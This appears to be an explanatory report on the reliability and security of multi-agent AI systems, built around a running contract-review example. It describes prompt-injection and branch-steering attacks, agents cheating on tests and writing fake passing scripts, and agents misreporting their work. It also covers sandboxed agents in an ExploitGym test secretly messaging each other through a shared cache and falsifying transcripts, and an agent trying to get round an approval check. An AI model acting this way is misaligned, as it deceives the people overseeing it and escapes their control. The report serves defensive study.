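A false value can arise without a planted instruction, including through an honest misreading. The supplier could also attach a cover sheet that gives the notice period as twelve months, hoping that a hurried reader won't check clause 14.2. Jacob and colleagues exclude such misleading content from their definition of prompt injection and state that their method does not prevent it.

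An attacker can also use false values to choose between the actions in a plan. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard et al., 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that work by looking at a screen and clicking. The privileged model can't see the screen, so its plan includes alternatives, such as closing a cookie notice if there is one. An advertisement that looks like a cookie notice can lead the quarantined model to return the advertisement's position, and the agent then clicks on the advertisement. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering, because the attacker picks an action already in the plan rather than adding one. They tried two checks, comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code and asking an independent model, and designed attacks to show the limits of each. They conclude that, for this kind of agent, the order of actions can be guaranteed but any defence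 against false values will be probabilistic.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) acknowledges that a fixed plan isn't enough and proposes limiting in advance what each branch may do. The contract program could do something similar, for example by putting any contract with an end date after 2027 on a list for a person to read instead of skipping it.

Peters-Gill and colleagues also found false values in runs without an attack. Some subagents couldn't find data for the machine or dates in the request, so they returned data for a nearby machine or period. The calling agent had written its program before seeing the answer, and the program carried on with the wrong data. If the answer had to include the machine and dates it covered, the program could compare them with the request. This would catch an honest substitution, but a model under an attacker's influence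 could falsify those fields too.

### Checking a value without reading the text

Restricted answers are harder to check. A quotation from clause 14.2 would help the primary agent confirm the notice period, but it is free text and could contain a planted line. A field for explaining why an answer is "unclear" has the same risk. If the primary agent reads that field, it is no longer protected, however strict the other fields are.

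One solution is to let the primary agent handle free text without reading it, as with $VAR2 in Willison's design. Jacob and colleagues' meeting planner puts a meeting's description straight into the calendar this way. The text can still do harm when a person or another model reads it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that a quarantined model that drafts an email could hide private data in the draft or plant a new instruction there for the recipient's assistant. A message could also trick a person into copying something to a website.

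Another solution is to return a location instead of a quotation. The bug-fixing agent received file and line numbers, and software turned the file numbers back into names. For contract 17, the quarantined model could return the notice period along with the page and clause number. The primary agent would read only these numbers. Software could then show the page to a lawyer next to the extracted notice period, so the lawyer could check whether the clause supports it.

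Having another quarantined model read the contract helps less against a planted line than against accidental misreadings, because both models would read the same line and might return the same false date. The shopping agent was better protected because it took the median score from reviews by different people, so one false review among eleven could move the result only as far as a neighbouring score. A contract file has no such independent sources. The nearest equivalent is information from outside the file, such as the company's own signed copy or its payment records.

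### What a fixed plan cannot do

Peters-Gill and colleagues traced most failures on ordinary tasks to programs that a model had written before it saw any data. If contract 3 refers to a master agreement in another folder, an ordinary subagent can open it, but a CaMeL program opens it only if the privileged model wrote code for that case beforehand.

A longer plan can cover more possibilities. Foerster and colleagues' plans for using a computer averaged about 41 tool calls, compared with 5 on AgentDojo, and roughly half of the steps were alternatives that a given run never used. The resulting agents kept up to 57 per cent of the performance of unrestricted frontier models. Foerster and colleagues argue that many alternatives, such as dealing with cookie notices, come up in almost every task, so a developer can write them once and reuse them.

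Some requests, such as "Do whatever this email asks", leave the agent nothing to plan because the email has to determine the actions. Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeeded much more often on requests of this kind than on those that named the action, and they note that people commonly leave details for the agent to work out. *AgentDyn* (2026), which uses more open-ended tasks than AgentDojo, found that GPT-4o completed far fewer tasks with any of the defences it compared than without one. Results from AgentDojo may therefore understate how much defences reduce task completion in everyday use.

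Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept this loss of flexibility. They think general-purpose agents built on current language models probably cannot offer reliable safety guarantees, so they recommend building agents for narrower tasks. Most of the contract review is narrow enough to handle this way. A quarantined model can return an end date, a fee and a page number for each contract, and ordinary software can build the list. Contracts that refer to other documents, or that the model marks "unclear", can go to a lawyer. The address for each termination letter should come from the company's own register, which suppliers cannot change by editing a contract.

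## When the second model does something other than what was asked

The planted lines in contract 17 came from a supplier with a reason to mislead the company, but a subagent can also do something other than what was asked when nobody is attacking it. Suppose it returns this answer: "Yes. The contract ends on 11 November 2026 with no exit fee. I read the main agreement and every schedule." The format is correct, and the software reports that the run finished normally. The primary agent would receive the same text if the subagent had misread a schedule, skipped it, or damaged it and tried to hide the damage.

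### Three ways to reach the same false answer

An honest mistake is a wrong result from a real attempt. For example, the subagent opens every file but misreads a minimum term of "36 months" as "3 months" because the scan is poor.

A subagent takes a shortcut when it satisfies the wording of the request, or passes the check on its answer, without doing the work the user needs. For example, it might search the folder for "exit fee", find nothing, and fill in every field without opening the schedules.

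A subagent's output can also serve an aim other than the user's, either because the subagent is obeying a planted instruction (prompt injection) or because its training left it with a tendency that conflicts with the user's interests. For instance, it might accidentally overwrite a schedule, then report that there is no exit fee so that nobody opens the file. "Aim" here means what the output tends to bring about, and doesn't imply that the model has wishes like a person's.

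| What happened | What a full record would contain | Likely effect of asking again |
|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | The subagent opened the schedule and drew the wrong conclusion | A fresh attempt may be right, unless the scan misleads it again |
| Shortcut | One search, and no schedule opened | The same shortcut, unless the request or the check changes |
| Another aim | A step that the request didn't call for, such as overwriting a file | Possibly a more convincing false answer |

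An honest mistake can look like success even to the agent that makes it. In *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski (2026) asked agents to copy a file to a named storage site. Some models gave the site's ordinary name where the service needed an internal identifier. The service accepted the call and reported no error, but it didn't copy the file.

The clearest evidence of other aims comes from *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against the user's intention. METR scores each case for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and deception (what it did to conceal its actions). Of these cases, 25 had elements of both, and in 5 the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. The catalogue can't show how common such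 behaviour is, because METR picked the most interesting cases from its own tests and took the others from what AI companies chose to disclose.

### Shortcuts that count as success

When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as raising a score by exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating attempts.

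| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these figures robust.

A primary agent that receives only "done" counts every shortcut as a success. Suppose a developer gives two models 100 jobs each. Model A solves 70, takes a shortcut on 5 and reports failure on 25. Model B solves 60, takes a shortcut on 25 and reports failure on 15. A developer who compares only the number of jobs reported as done will pick model B, by 85 to 75, although it solved fewer jobs and took more shortcuts. About 93 per cent of model A's "done" reports are genuine, compared with 71 per cent of model B's.

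METR's tasks were tests with hidden answers, which a folder of contracts doesn't have. METR believes the prompts and the wording of the task can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate in secondary calls could be quite different. But a weak check allows shortcuts in ordinary work too. If the software accepts any answer with all its fields filled in, a subagent can pass without reading the contract.

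The check is particularly weak when the model that does the work also writes the check. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes an agent that had to build coding exercises and the tests that graded them. In early runs, the agent often wrote a script that ran no real tests and exited with code 0, which signals success to other software. Automatic checks for such scripts didn't end the problem, because agents used other commands to get around them.

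### How often agents misreport their work

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* compared 435 reports from real coding sessions with records of what the agent had done, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37 per cent). In a separate collection of 339 false or unsupported claims, which agents had admitted to after users challenged them, 69 per cent overstated how far the task had succeeded.

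In one session, an agent tried to repair a database with missing tables by adding code to create them, and it told the user that the tables would now exist. But the code discarded every instruction it was supposed to run, because each block began with a comment. The user discovered the failure after restarting the server and getting the same errors. A primary agent in the user's place might have gone straight to the next step.

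Anthropic found clear failures less often in everyday use. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that in 16 of 886 sampled uses (1.8 per cent), a nearly final version of Mythos 5 reported work as done or verified when it wasn't. In 41 (4.6 per cent), it stated an unverified guess as fact. In one of the 16 cases, it told a user that it had verified a change "end-to-end" after running only static checks, and the new workflow failed as soon as the user ran it.

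These percentages aren't directly comparable with the 37 per cent. The reports study counted any unsupported claim about the work, while Anthropic had Claude search for clear problems and for mistakes that a competent employee wouldn't make. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classifies failures described by users. In 679 of these reports, or 10.3 per cent, the agent had misrepresented its own actions. That percentage is a share of complaints, so it doesn't measure how likely a task is to go wrong this way. In one case, a user discovered that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged after reporting otherwise.

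These figures are all about reports to people, who can restart a server or object to an implausible claim. They don't measure how often a subagent misreports its work to the agent that called it, and nobody seems to have published a measurement of that rate.

Anthropic describes one case in which a questionable claim passed from a subagent through the primary agent to the user. While investigating an incident that followed a software release, Claude relayed a subagent's claim linking an alert to a change in that release. The alert had gone off about three and a half minutes before anyone switched the change on, so the change couldn't have caused it. The subagent's own report put the alert four minutes before the change, but Claude compared the times only after the user questioned the connection.

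There is even less evidence about answers that steer a caller's later behaviour rather than just giving it a wrong fact. METR mentions incidents at OpenAI in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to instruct another instance to conceal evidence of misalignment. It doesn't say how many there were or whether either instance had called the other as a tool. A returned answer could contain such an instruction, but nobody appears to have measured how often this happens or how often the caller complies.

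### The record that isolation removes

A record of the second model's actions can often reveal a shortcut immediately. In another of Anthropic's examples, Claude reported, in what read like a test result, that credentials stored in two places would conflict, which would be a security problem. When the user asked if it had proof, Claude checked the session it had created for the test and found no events, because it had never run the test.

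A subagent's record stays out of the primary agent's context, and the software determines whether anyone can read it later. OpenDev, an open-source coding agent described in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026), doesn't save its subagents' messages. In the delegation experiments for *K2-Horizon*, the primary agent's record also contains only the call and the subagent's report, but a separate document preserves the subagent's detailed work.

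A model with the records can detect many false reports. In the study that produced the 37 per cent figure, GPT-6 Astra received each report, the preceding record of the work and guidance on common kinds of false claim. It scored 93 per cent on 419 reports, measured by macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful reports. With the same records and only a one-line question, it scored about 13 points lower. The comparison doesn't include a detector without the records, so it can't show how much they contributed.

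If the primary agent read every record, it would lose much of the benefit of isolation. A separate checker could read them instead and return only the claims that lack support. The checker should see the subagent's tool calls and results but not its explanations, for the same reason that a reviewer shouldn't see the first model's reasoning.

A complete list of tool calls isn't always enough to tell the three kinds apart. A subagent that misreads page 12 and one that reads it correctly but reports something false may open the same files. If the record includes the text of the page, a reader can see that both answers are wrong, but not why.

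### Judging by a fragment or by a name

*Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model given only a narrow piece of a task can't judge the purpose of the whole. The primary agent knows more about the purpose, but it may have poor reasons for believing one subagent over another.

*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* found that the model family a subagent was said to belong to affected whether the orchestrator trusted it to check the work or carry it out. The paper tested 16 combinations of orchestrator and agent software. In each task, one of four subagents had a risky goal and the other three were on the user's side.

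When another subagent contradicted the risky answer, the orchestrator still acted on the risky one in 72 per cent of cases on average (48 to 100 per cent across the systems). In tasks where it had to consult all four subagents, a safer answer was available 84 per cent of the time but decided the outcome only 25 per cent of the time. These figures include every reason an orchestrator had for ignoring a warning, so they don't measure the effect of identity alone. Open contradiction also seems to have been uncommon, since the risky subagent was contradicted but kept its influence in only 760 of 27,826 valid runs.

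Of the three defences tested, hiding the identities helped most consistently. Telling the orchestrator to verify before acting helped only when the software returned enough evidence to check. In the contract review, the software could return the clause with the answer instead of the model's name. A developer with good reason to prefer one model for a job can still apply that preference when choosing the subagent.

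### Isolation that did not hold

Subagents may be able to influence one another even when each has a separate context. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a case from July 2026, when OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills. Each agent was supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and about 700 went on to take part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

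The agents worked in separate sandboxes (restricted computing environments), but they installed software through the same package repository, whose cache wasn't designed to isolate users from each other. Agents could leave messages for others by creating directories in the cache, which required only the minimal permissions needed to install packages.

The messages changed what other agents did. Unintended faults in the test had made many of the agents' tasks impossible, and these agents began looking for a way to trick the automatic scorer. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and the recipients often passed parts of them on. In 30 runs that METR sampled at random, 9 agents had received work that came from this agent. METR's counts are approximate because it relied heavily on AI agents, which it calls "often-unreliable", to analyse the records.

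These agents were parallel runs of a test, with no primary agent to call them and combine their answers, so we can't estimate from this incident how often ordinary subagents would contact one another. It does show that separate contexts and sandboxes don't isolate agents that can write to a service they share. The same gap could undermine a check by a second model if that model can read the first one's answer.

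### What a caller can require

The safest way to limit what a subagent does is to limit its permissions. The subagent for contract 17, for example, needs only to read and search one folder. In OpenDev, Bui gives each subagent a list of allowed tools and never shows it descriptions of any others. A planning mode allows only reading. Other layers can require approval for a command or block known dangerous ones, so if one layer fails, the others still apply. Bui describes these design decisions but doesn't establish how much harm the layers prevent. Given the message board case, shared services probably belong on the list of permissions too. If a subagent needs to install packages, the developer should give it a cache that no other agent uses.

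A caller should also ask for evidence that it can check without trusting the second model. Orzechowski and colleagues had an operator define success before the agent started, for example as a file of the expected size reaching the right site within 30 seconds. A program outside the agent's session, with read-only access, checked the site every three seconds. Of 56 runs with no added fault and no enforcement, 23 missed the deadline. When the software withheld every completion report until the program confirmed the result, all accepted results remained consistent with later observations. The check covers only what the operator wrote down, so a file of the right size could pass with the wrong contents. The experiment didn't test agents that try to evade the check.

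No program can confirm the meaning of a contract this directly. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) recommends dividing a task until the available methods can verify each part. The primary agent could ask for the notice clause, the end date and every payment separately, and check each answer. If the subagent calls another model, the paper's scheme also requires the primary agent to use a signed statement to check that the subagent verified that model's work. A signature can show who made the statement and that nobody altered it, but not that the subagent's check was thorough.

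Software that the subagent can't alter should keep the record of the subagent's actions. No agent in the 44 incidents METR catalogued effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs. But the ExploitGym agents worked out how to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran, and METR found small falsified passages in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. For the contract review, the file server's list of opened files is therefore better evidence than a list in the subagent's transcript.

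Irreversible steps, such as sending a termination letter, need a person's approval. The approval rule shouldn't depend on information that the agent controls. In a case Anthropic describes, a code change needed two approvals because an agent had written it. Claude followed a note in its own memory files and tried to record the user as the author, which would have reduced the requirement to one. A separate permission check blocked the attempt. The approval request also has to include the letter itself, the address and the relevant clause, because a person who sees only the subagent's summary is no better able than the primary agent to notice that it is false.

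## Finding where an error entered

Suppose the company sends the termination letter for contract 17, and the supplier replies with an invoice for an $8,000 exit fee. The list entry was "yes" and should have been "no", but a developer can't tell from the entry whether the error came from the request, the subagent's reading of the contract, the answer it returned or the primary agent's use of that answer. A developer who guesses wrong could spend a week improving how the subagent reads contracts when the fault is a sentence missing from the request, an omission that has probably caused errors in other entries too.

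### A tracing procedure

1. Record every request, the full transcript of each secondary model, every returned answer and what the primary agent did with it. The record should include the model versions and a copy of the files, because a rerun on edited files tests something else. The software has to save all this from the start, since some systems discard a subagent's transcript.

2. Read the record in order and find the first message that is false or incomplete. For each message, the developer should check whether it is true, and whether it follows from what its author had received.

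3. Replace that message with a correct one, change nothing before it, and run the system again from there. The rerun should use copies of the files and must not send real letters.

4. Repeat the rerun several times, and repeat the original version equally often without the replacement, because the result may vary by chance.

*DoVer* (2025) describes a system that automates much of this. It splits the log of a failed run into separate attempts at the task, proposes a faulty step in each, turns the proposal into an edit, and replays the attempt with that edit. It then compares the new run with the original on task success and a progress score.

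The replacement request must not reveal the answer. If it includes "Contract 17 has an $8,000 exit fee, so report it", the subagent will probably report the fee whatever the original fault was. For a similar reason, the replay algorithm in *Repair or Resample?* (2026) builds its correction without the judge's explanation or anything else derived from the evaluation of the final result.

### One wrong entry, four causes

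The table shows four records that end in the same false "yes".

| Where the error entered | What the record shows | Replacement to test |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The request never mentions exit fees. The subagent correctly reports that the contract allows termination on 30 days' notice. | Add the user's own words to the request and run the subagent again. |
| Reading | The request asks about every payment. The subagent opens the right schedule, overlooks a clause on "break costs" and concludes that there is no fee. | Correct that conclusion in the subagent's transcript and let it finish. |
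| Summary | The subagent notes the $8,000 fee while reading, but its final message says only "Yes, on 30 days' notice." | Add the fee to the returned answer and let the primary agent continue. |
| Primary agent's use | The returned answer is "Yes, if the company pays a fee of $8,000." The primary agent enters "yes". | Correct the entry and run the later steps again. |

A successful rerun doesn't always show exactly where the error entered. Correcting the returned answer would probably fix the entry in each of the first three cases, so it shows only that the error entered at that message or earlier. To test the request, the developer has to correct only the request and let the subagent do its own reading. If the subagent then reports the fee, the request was at fault, but if it still misses the fee, the reading or the summary is also at fault. Srivastava and colleagues made a similar distinction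 in their audit, separating hand-off losses from implementation errors.

The original system might sometimes get contract 17 right without any change. If it does so in 30 per cent of runs, one correct rerun after a replacement is weak evidence that the replacement fixed the error. The evidence would be stronger if the original request produced the wrong entry in 7 of 10 runs and the corrected request did so in 1 of 10. If the correction had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur only about 2 per cent of the time. At 20,000 tokens per contract, these 20 runs use about 400,000 tokens, half as much as reading all 40 contracts once, so they are best reserved for errors that are serious or likely to recur.

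Sometimes replacing a single message does not correct the result. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, replay could verify a decisive step in only 11.1 per cent of failed runs. The share varied with the agent and the kind of task. In the contract review, the request might omit exit fees, and the primary agent might also ignore any fee the subagent mentions. Correcting only the request would leave the entry wrong, so the developer would have to replace both messages.

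### Measuring how an error changes along the way

The tracing procedure explains one failure, but a developer who runs the same workflow every day may also want to know which agents tend to pass errors on. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for this called REPA, which runs the system twice on the same question, once unchanged and once with an error added to the input of one or more agents. Gurram's injected-argument experiment also used such pairs, but mainly compared the final results. REPA also compares what happens at each agent in between.

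A language model scores how much each agent's input and output differ between the two runs, from 0 for no difference to 1. REPA then estimates how strongly each agent responds. In the simplest case, with one kind of error, the estimate for an agent is a single number m:

change in output = m × change in input.

An agent with m below 1 damps errors and one with m above 1 enlarges them. When two agents work in sequence and the second receives only the first one's output, the predicted change in the final answer is

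y = m₂ × m₁ × z,

where z is the change in the first agent's input. Suppose a false cover sheet changes a subagent's input by 0.4. The subagent checks the sheet against the contract and corrects part of the error, so its m is 0.5 and its output changes by 0.2. The primary agent draws several conclusions from that output and has an m of 1.5, so the final answer changes by 0.3. The workflow as a whole reduces the error to three quarters of its original size, even though one of its agents enlarges it.

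If the error can also reach the primary agent by another path, REPA adds the contributions. Suppose the primary agent also sees a short extract from the cover sheet, which changes its input by another 0.12. Its total input change is then 0.32, and the final answer changes by 0.48. The full method tracks four kinds of error, including factual errors and irrelevant content, so each m becomes a table of numbers that also accounts for one kind of error leading to another. The method separately estimates how messages combine to form each agent's input.

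### What REPA predicted and repaired

The main experiments tested Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, using six workflows that included a sequence, a debate and a vote. An error given to every agent that read the shared input lowered accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, while an error given to one agent lowered it by about 2 to 4. This supports checking anything that goes into all 40 requests more carefully than a detail about one contract.

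Yu and colleagues fitted REPA on some questions and used it to predict how much the final answers to other questions would change. They scored the predictions by Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and equals 1 when they agree completely. REPA averaged 0.84, compared with 0.47 for direct regression, which predicts the final change from the initial one without accounting for the agents in between.

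REPA was much better at ranking the set-ups than at predicting the size of the change. Its average error was 0.22 to 0.24 on the 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.25 to 0.26 for direct regression. On a wider ten-subject benchmark, the Spearman correlation was lowest for the hardest subject to predict, at 0.50, and highest for questions about DNA, at 0.93. The scoring behind the original predictions also wasn't fully blind, because the scorer received some information about the added error, though it was told not to treat this as evidence.

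The same approach can suggest where to intervene. The agent whose output got worse by the largest amount isn't necessarily the source, since it may have received bad input. REPA subtracts the part that earlier agents explain:

unexplained decline = agent's decline − w × earlier agent's decline.

Here w is the share of a decline that the earlier agent normally passes on. If w is 1 and the subagent's work declines by 0.6 while the primary agent's declines by 0.7, the subagent accounts for all but 0.1 of the primary agent's decline. The developer should look at the subagent first, even though the primary agent shows the larger decline.

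Yu and colleagues tested this in a recovery experiment with the 14-billion-parameter model. They disabled one or two agents by instructing them to return a placeholder, then let each repair method restore one agent's normal instructions. Accuracy was about 17 per cent with the faults, 31 per cent after REPA chose which agent to restore, and 32 per cent in the system without faults. Choosing the agent with the largest change worked less well. In a separate test with a known disabled agent, REPA identified that agent 77 per cent of the time, while choosing the agent with the largest change did so 43 per cent of the time.

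Finding the faults in these tests is easier than finding a misread contract. The disabled agents did no useful work, and the scorer checked only for missing work, so a wrong but complete answer counted as work done. The repair method also needed a healthy run for comparison, which a developer trying to explain one wrong entry may not have.

### What a linear model of text cannot capture

REPA assumes that doubling the change in an agent's input doubles the change in its output, which is often untrue of text. Removing the one word "not" from a termination clause can reverse the answer, while rewriting the whole clause in plainer language may leave the answer unchanged. The scorer can allow for some of this by judging meaning instead of counting words, but an agent can still switch abruptly from "yes" to "no" once a doubt becomes strong enough.

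REPA also adds up the effects of several errors. But one error can reveal another, as when two subagents report different notice periods and the primary agent rechecks the contract. REPA can't represent errors that offset each other in this way, because its fitted coefficients are never negative. It also predicts no change in the output when the measured input doesn't change, although two runs with identical input can differ by chance.

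Even an accurate prediction would estimate only how much the text changes, not the probability that the final answer is wrong, and a small change can put a false "yes" in the list. Yu and colleagues also tested only fixed workflows, not agents that use tools and choose their own next steps. A contract subagent that decides which schedule to open takes a different path each time, so its responses may be harder to estimate. Yu and colleagues recommend about 100 measurements per agent, which is reasonable for a workflow in daily use but too many for tracing one bad entry.

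### Reading the record of a finished run

Replay isn't always possible. The files may have changed, or the provider may have withdrawn the model, and then the developer has only the record. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, found that wrong runs often finish without any clear error signal, and that different models can attribute the same failure to different causes, even with the same evidence and definitions.

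Agreeing on a list of possible failures can make such judgements more consistent. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri and colleagues, 2025) presents one such list, MAST, with 14 failure modes derived from 150 records. The full collection has more than 1,600 annotated records from seven agent frameworks. The modes fall into three groups: faults in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and faults in checking the result. Human annotators agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.88. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 for perfect agreement.) *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) cites a kappa of 0.77 between MAST's model-based annotator and experts.

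MAST's labels describe a failure but don't fully identify where it occurred. For example, "information withholding" means that an agent fails to share something relevant. The label fits both a primary agent that omits the user's remark about exit fees and a subagent that finds the fee but leaves it out of its answer, though these faults need different fixes. If the primary agent receives the fee and drops it, the closest label is "ignored other agent's input". *Ask Your Advisor* found this failure particularly often in software repair when something other than the agent decided when to consult a stronger model.

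A label also doesn't show what caused a run to fail. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to its own agents and found "incorrect verification", where an agent approves a wrong result, in 66 per cent of failed runs with Gemini 3 Flash and 14 per cent of successful ones. With GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 94 and 50 per cent. The failure is clearly associated with bad outcomes but doesn't always lead to them. Some of MAST's failure modes may also need adapting for isolated agents. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) argues that three of them, including the loss of conversation history, require a shared process and don't arise when each agent has its own context.

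### How well models locate the faulty step

According to *CoEvo-RSI* (2026), the Who&When benchmark from 2025 gives a model the full log of a failed run, and the model has to name the responsible agent and the step at which the failure became unrecoverable. The benchmark has 184 failed runs, 58 from hand-built systems and 126 from automatically generated ones.

Models often fail to identify the step where an error entered. *AgenTracer* tested models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and reports that the accuracy of reasoning models is generally below 10 per cent. In newer tests, *ReCast* (2026) had Qwen3.5-27B, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna go through the logs step by step. They picked the right step in about 11 to 32 per cent of cases on Who&When and a similar benchmark, TraceElephant.

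Such percentages should be compared with a simple baseline, because the faulty steps may cluster in one part of the log. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* found that the best result in the original Who&When study was worse than always choosing the last step on one subset of the data. Some later methods beat such rules by a factor of up to 3.2, so they get useful information from the log's content.

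Experts can also disagree about which step caused an error. If the request omits exit fees, the subagent mentions them anyway, and the primary agent ignores the warning, one expert might blame the request and another the primary agent. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore combines several annotations and allows more than one step to count as a cause.

*Who&When Pro* (2026) avoids much of this disagreement by creating the failures itself. Each of its 12,326 failed runs exactly replays the start of a successful run and then adds an error, so the faulty step is known in advance. *CoEvo-RSI* leaves out the single-agent runs because models locate the errors in them almost perfectly, far better than they do on Who&When. However, *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found cues in the benchmark that help predict the labels, and an inserted error may be more conspicuous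 than one an agent makes. High scores on the benchmark therefore don't establish that a model can trace ordinary mistakes equally well.

For now, a model is better suited to suggesting a few steps to examine than to giving the diagnosis. If it suggests the request, the subagent's reading of the schedule and the final summary, the developer can test those three by replacing each one instead of checking the whole transcript.

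### Reporting an error is not making one

Someone looking for the first false message can also wrongly blame an agent that noticed the mistake. A June 2026 preprint reported that agents' hallucination rate rose from 0.492 to 0.658 when they could read one another's outputs. Its author took this as evidence of contamination, meaning that one agent's false statement was spreading to the others. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026) withdraws that claim.

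In the experiments, three agents planned a trip, and the booking agent's instructions named the wrong city. A judge model compared each output with six facts and flagged anything incompatible with them. If the planner wrote that the booking record listed Lisbon but the task specified Barcelona, the judge could flag the planner for mentioning Lisbon, even though the planner had caught the error.

The original runs had saved only the judge's summaries, so Rodrigues couldn't score them again. He instead used 1,832 saved outputs from a later version of the study, which had shown a similar increase. Three judge models from different companies now labelled whether each output asserted a wrong value itself or attributed it to another source. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the travel agents, the average rates per fact were:

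| Measure | Agents exchange no messages | Agents see one another's outputs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong value asserted | 0.125 | 0.104 | −0.021 |
| Wrong value attributed to another source | 0.148 | 0.369 | +0.220 |
| Either of these | 0.273 | 0.473 | +0.200 |

Nearly all of the apparent contamination came from agents reporting a wrong value and attributing it to another source. Of the 50 outputs in which the planner or the adviser could see the booking agent's city, 49 attributed the wrong city to another source and one gave the right city. The small fall in asserted errors could be due to chance.

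Some errors may really have spread, since two of 40 comparable outputs from Llama agents adopted the wrong city. In later runs with 40 trials per arm, sharing outputs lowered the rate of asserted errors by 0.051 when two Claude judges had to agree, but raised it by 0.016 when either judge's label was enough. No human has yet checked the labels, and all the runs come from one experimental system. Still, these increases are much smaller than the original one.

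In the contract review, the same fault would lead to blaming a subagent that writes, "The cover sheet gives twelve months' notice, but clause 14.2 gives 30 days." Anyone tracing an error should check whether a message adopts the false value or only reports it. They need the message itself to do this, because a saved verdict such as "contains a contradiction" doesn't show which the message did.

### When the scoring rule fixes the result

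After an error enters, later steps may look worse than they are. In *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents*, Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) studied chains of up to eight tool calls, each using the previous call's result as input. They compared an agent's accuracy when it was given a correct history with its accuracy when it continued from its own earlier calls. By the sixth call, two small models continuing from their own calls had lost about 69 and 68 per cent of the accuracy they had with a correct history.

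The researchers also wanted to estimate how much an earlier error reduces accuracy, which they call severity, and how often agents recover. They defined severity as

1 − (accuracy after an error / accuracy without one).

The scoring rule counted a call as correct only if it exactly matched the corresponding call in a fixed, error-free sequence. Under this rule, none of the 869 calls made after an error was correct, so severity was exactly 1, and there were no recoveries in 580 opportunities.

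These results provide almost no information about the agents. The tools used hidden constants to calculate their outputs, so an agent that had made a wrong call could not work out the numbers in the error-free sequence. It could return to that sequence only by coincidence, with odds of about 1 in 100,000 per opportunity. An agent that corrected itself 20 per cent of the time would have scored the same as one that never did. A statistical model fitted to the data still gave severity values of 0.92 and 0.73, and the fit passed the standard checks.

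Noorain and colleagues scored the saved outputs again, asking whether each call continued correctly from the value the agent actually had. Severity fell to 0.15 for one model and 0.32 for the other, with wide 89 per cent intervals (0.02 to 0.27 and 0.07 to 0.50). The agents only had to copy a whole number and apply a simple rule, so results could differ for agents that have to interpret contracts.

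The distinction matters when the false "yes" for contract 17 leads to a termination letter and an inflated estimate of savings. Compared with an ideal run, the entry, the letter and the estimate are all wrong. But if the letter is properly drafted and the sum is correct for the list the agent had, the developer needs to fix only what produced the entry. Judging each step by the input it received can't replace a check of the final outcome, since every later step can be correct in this sense and the company will still receive the invoice.
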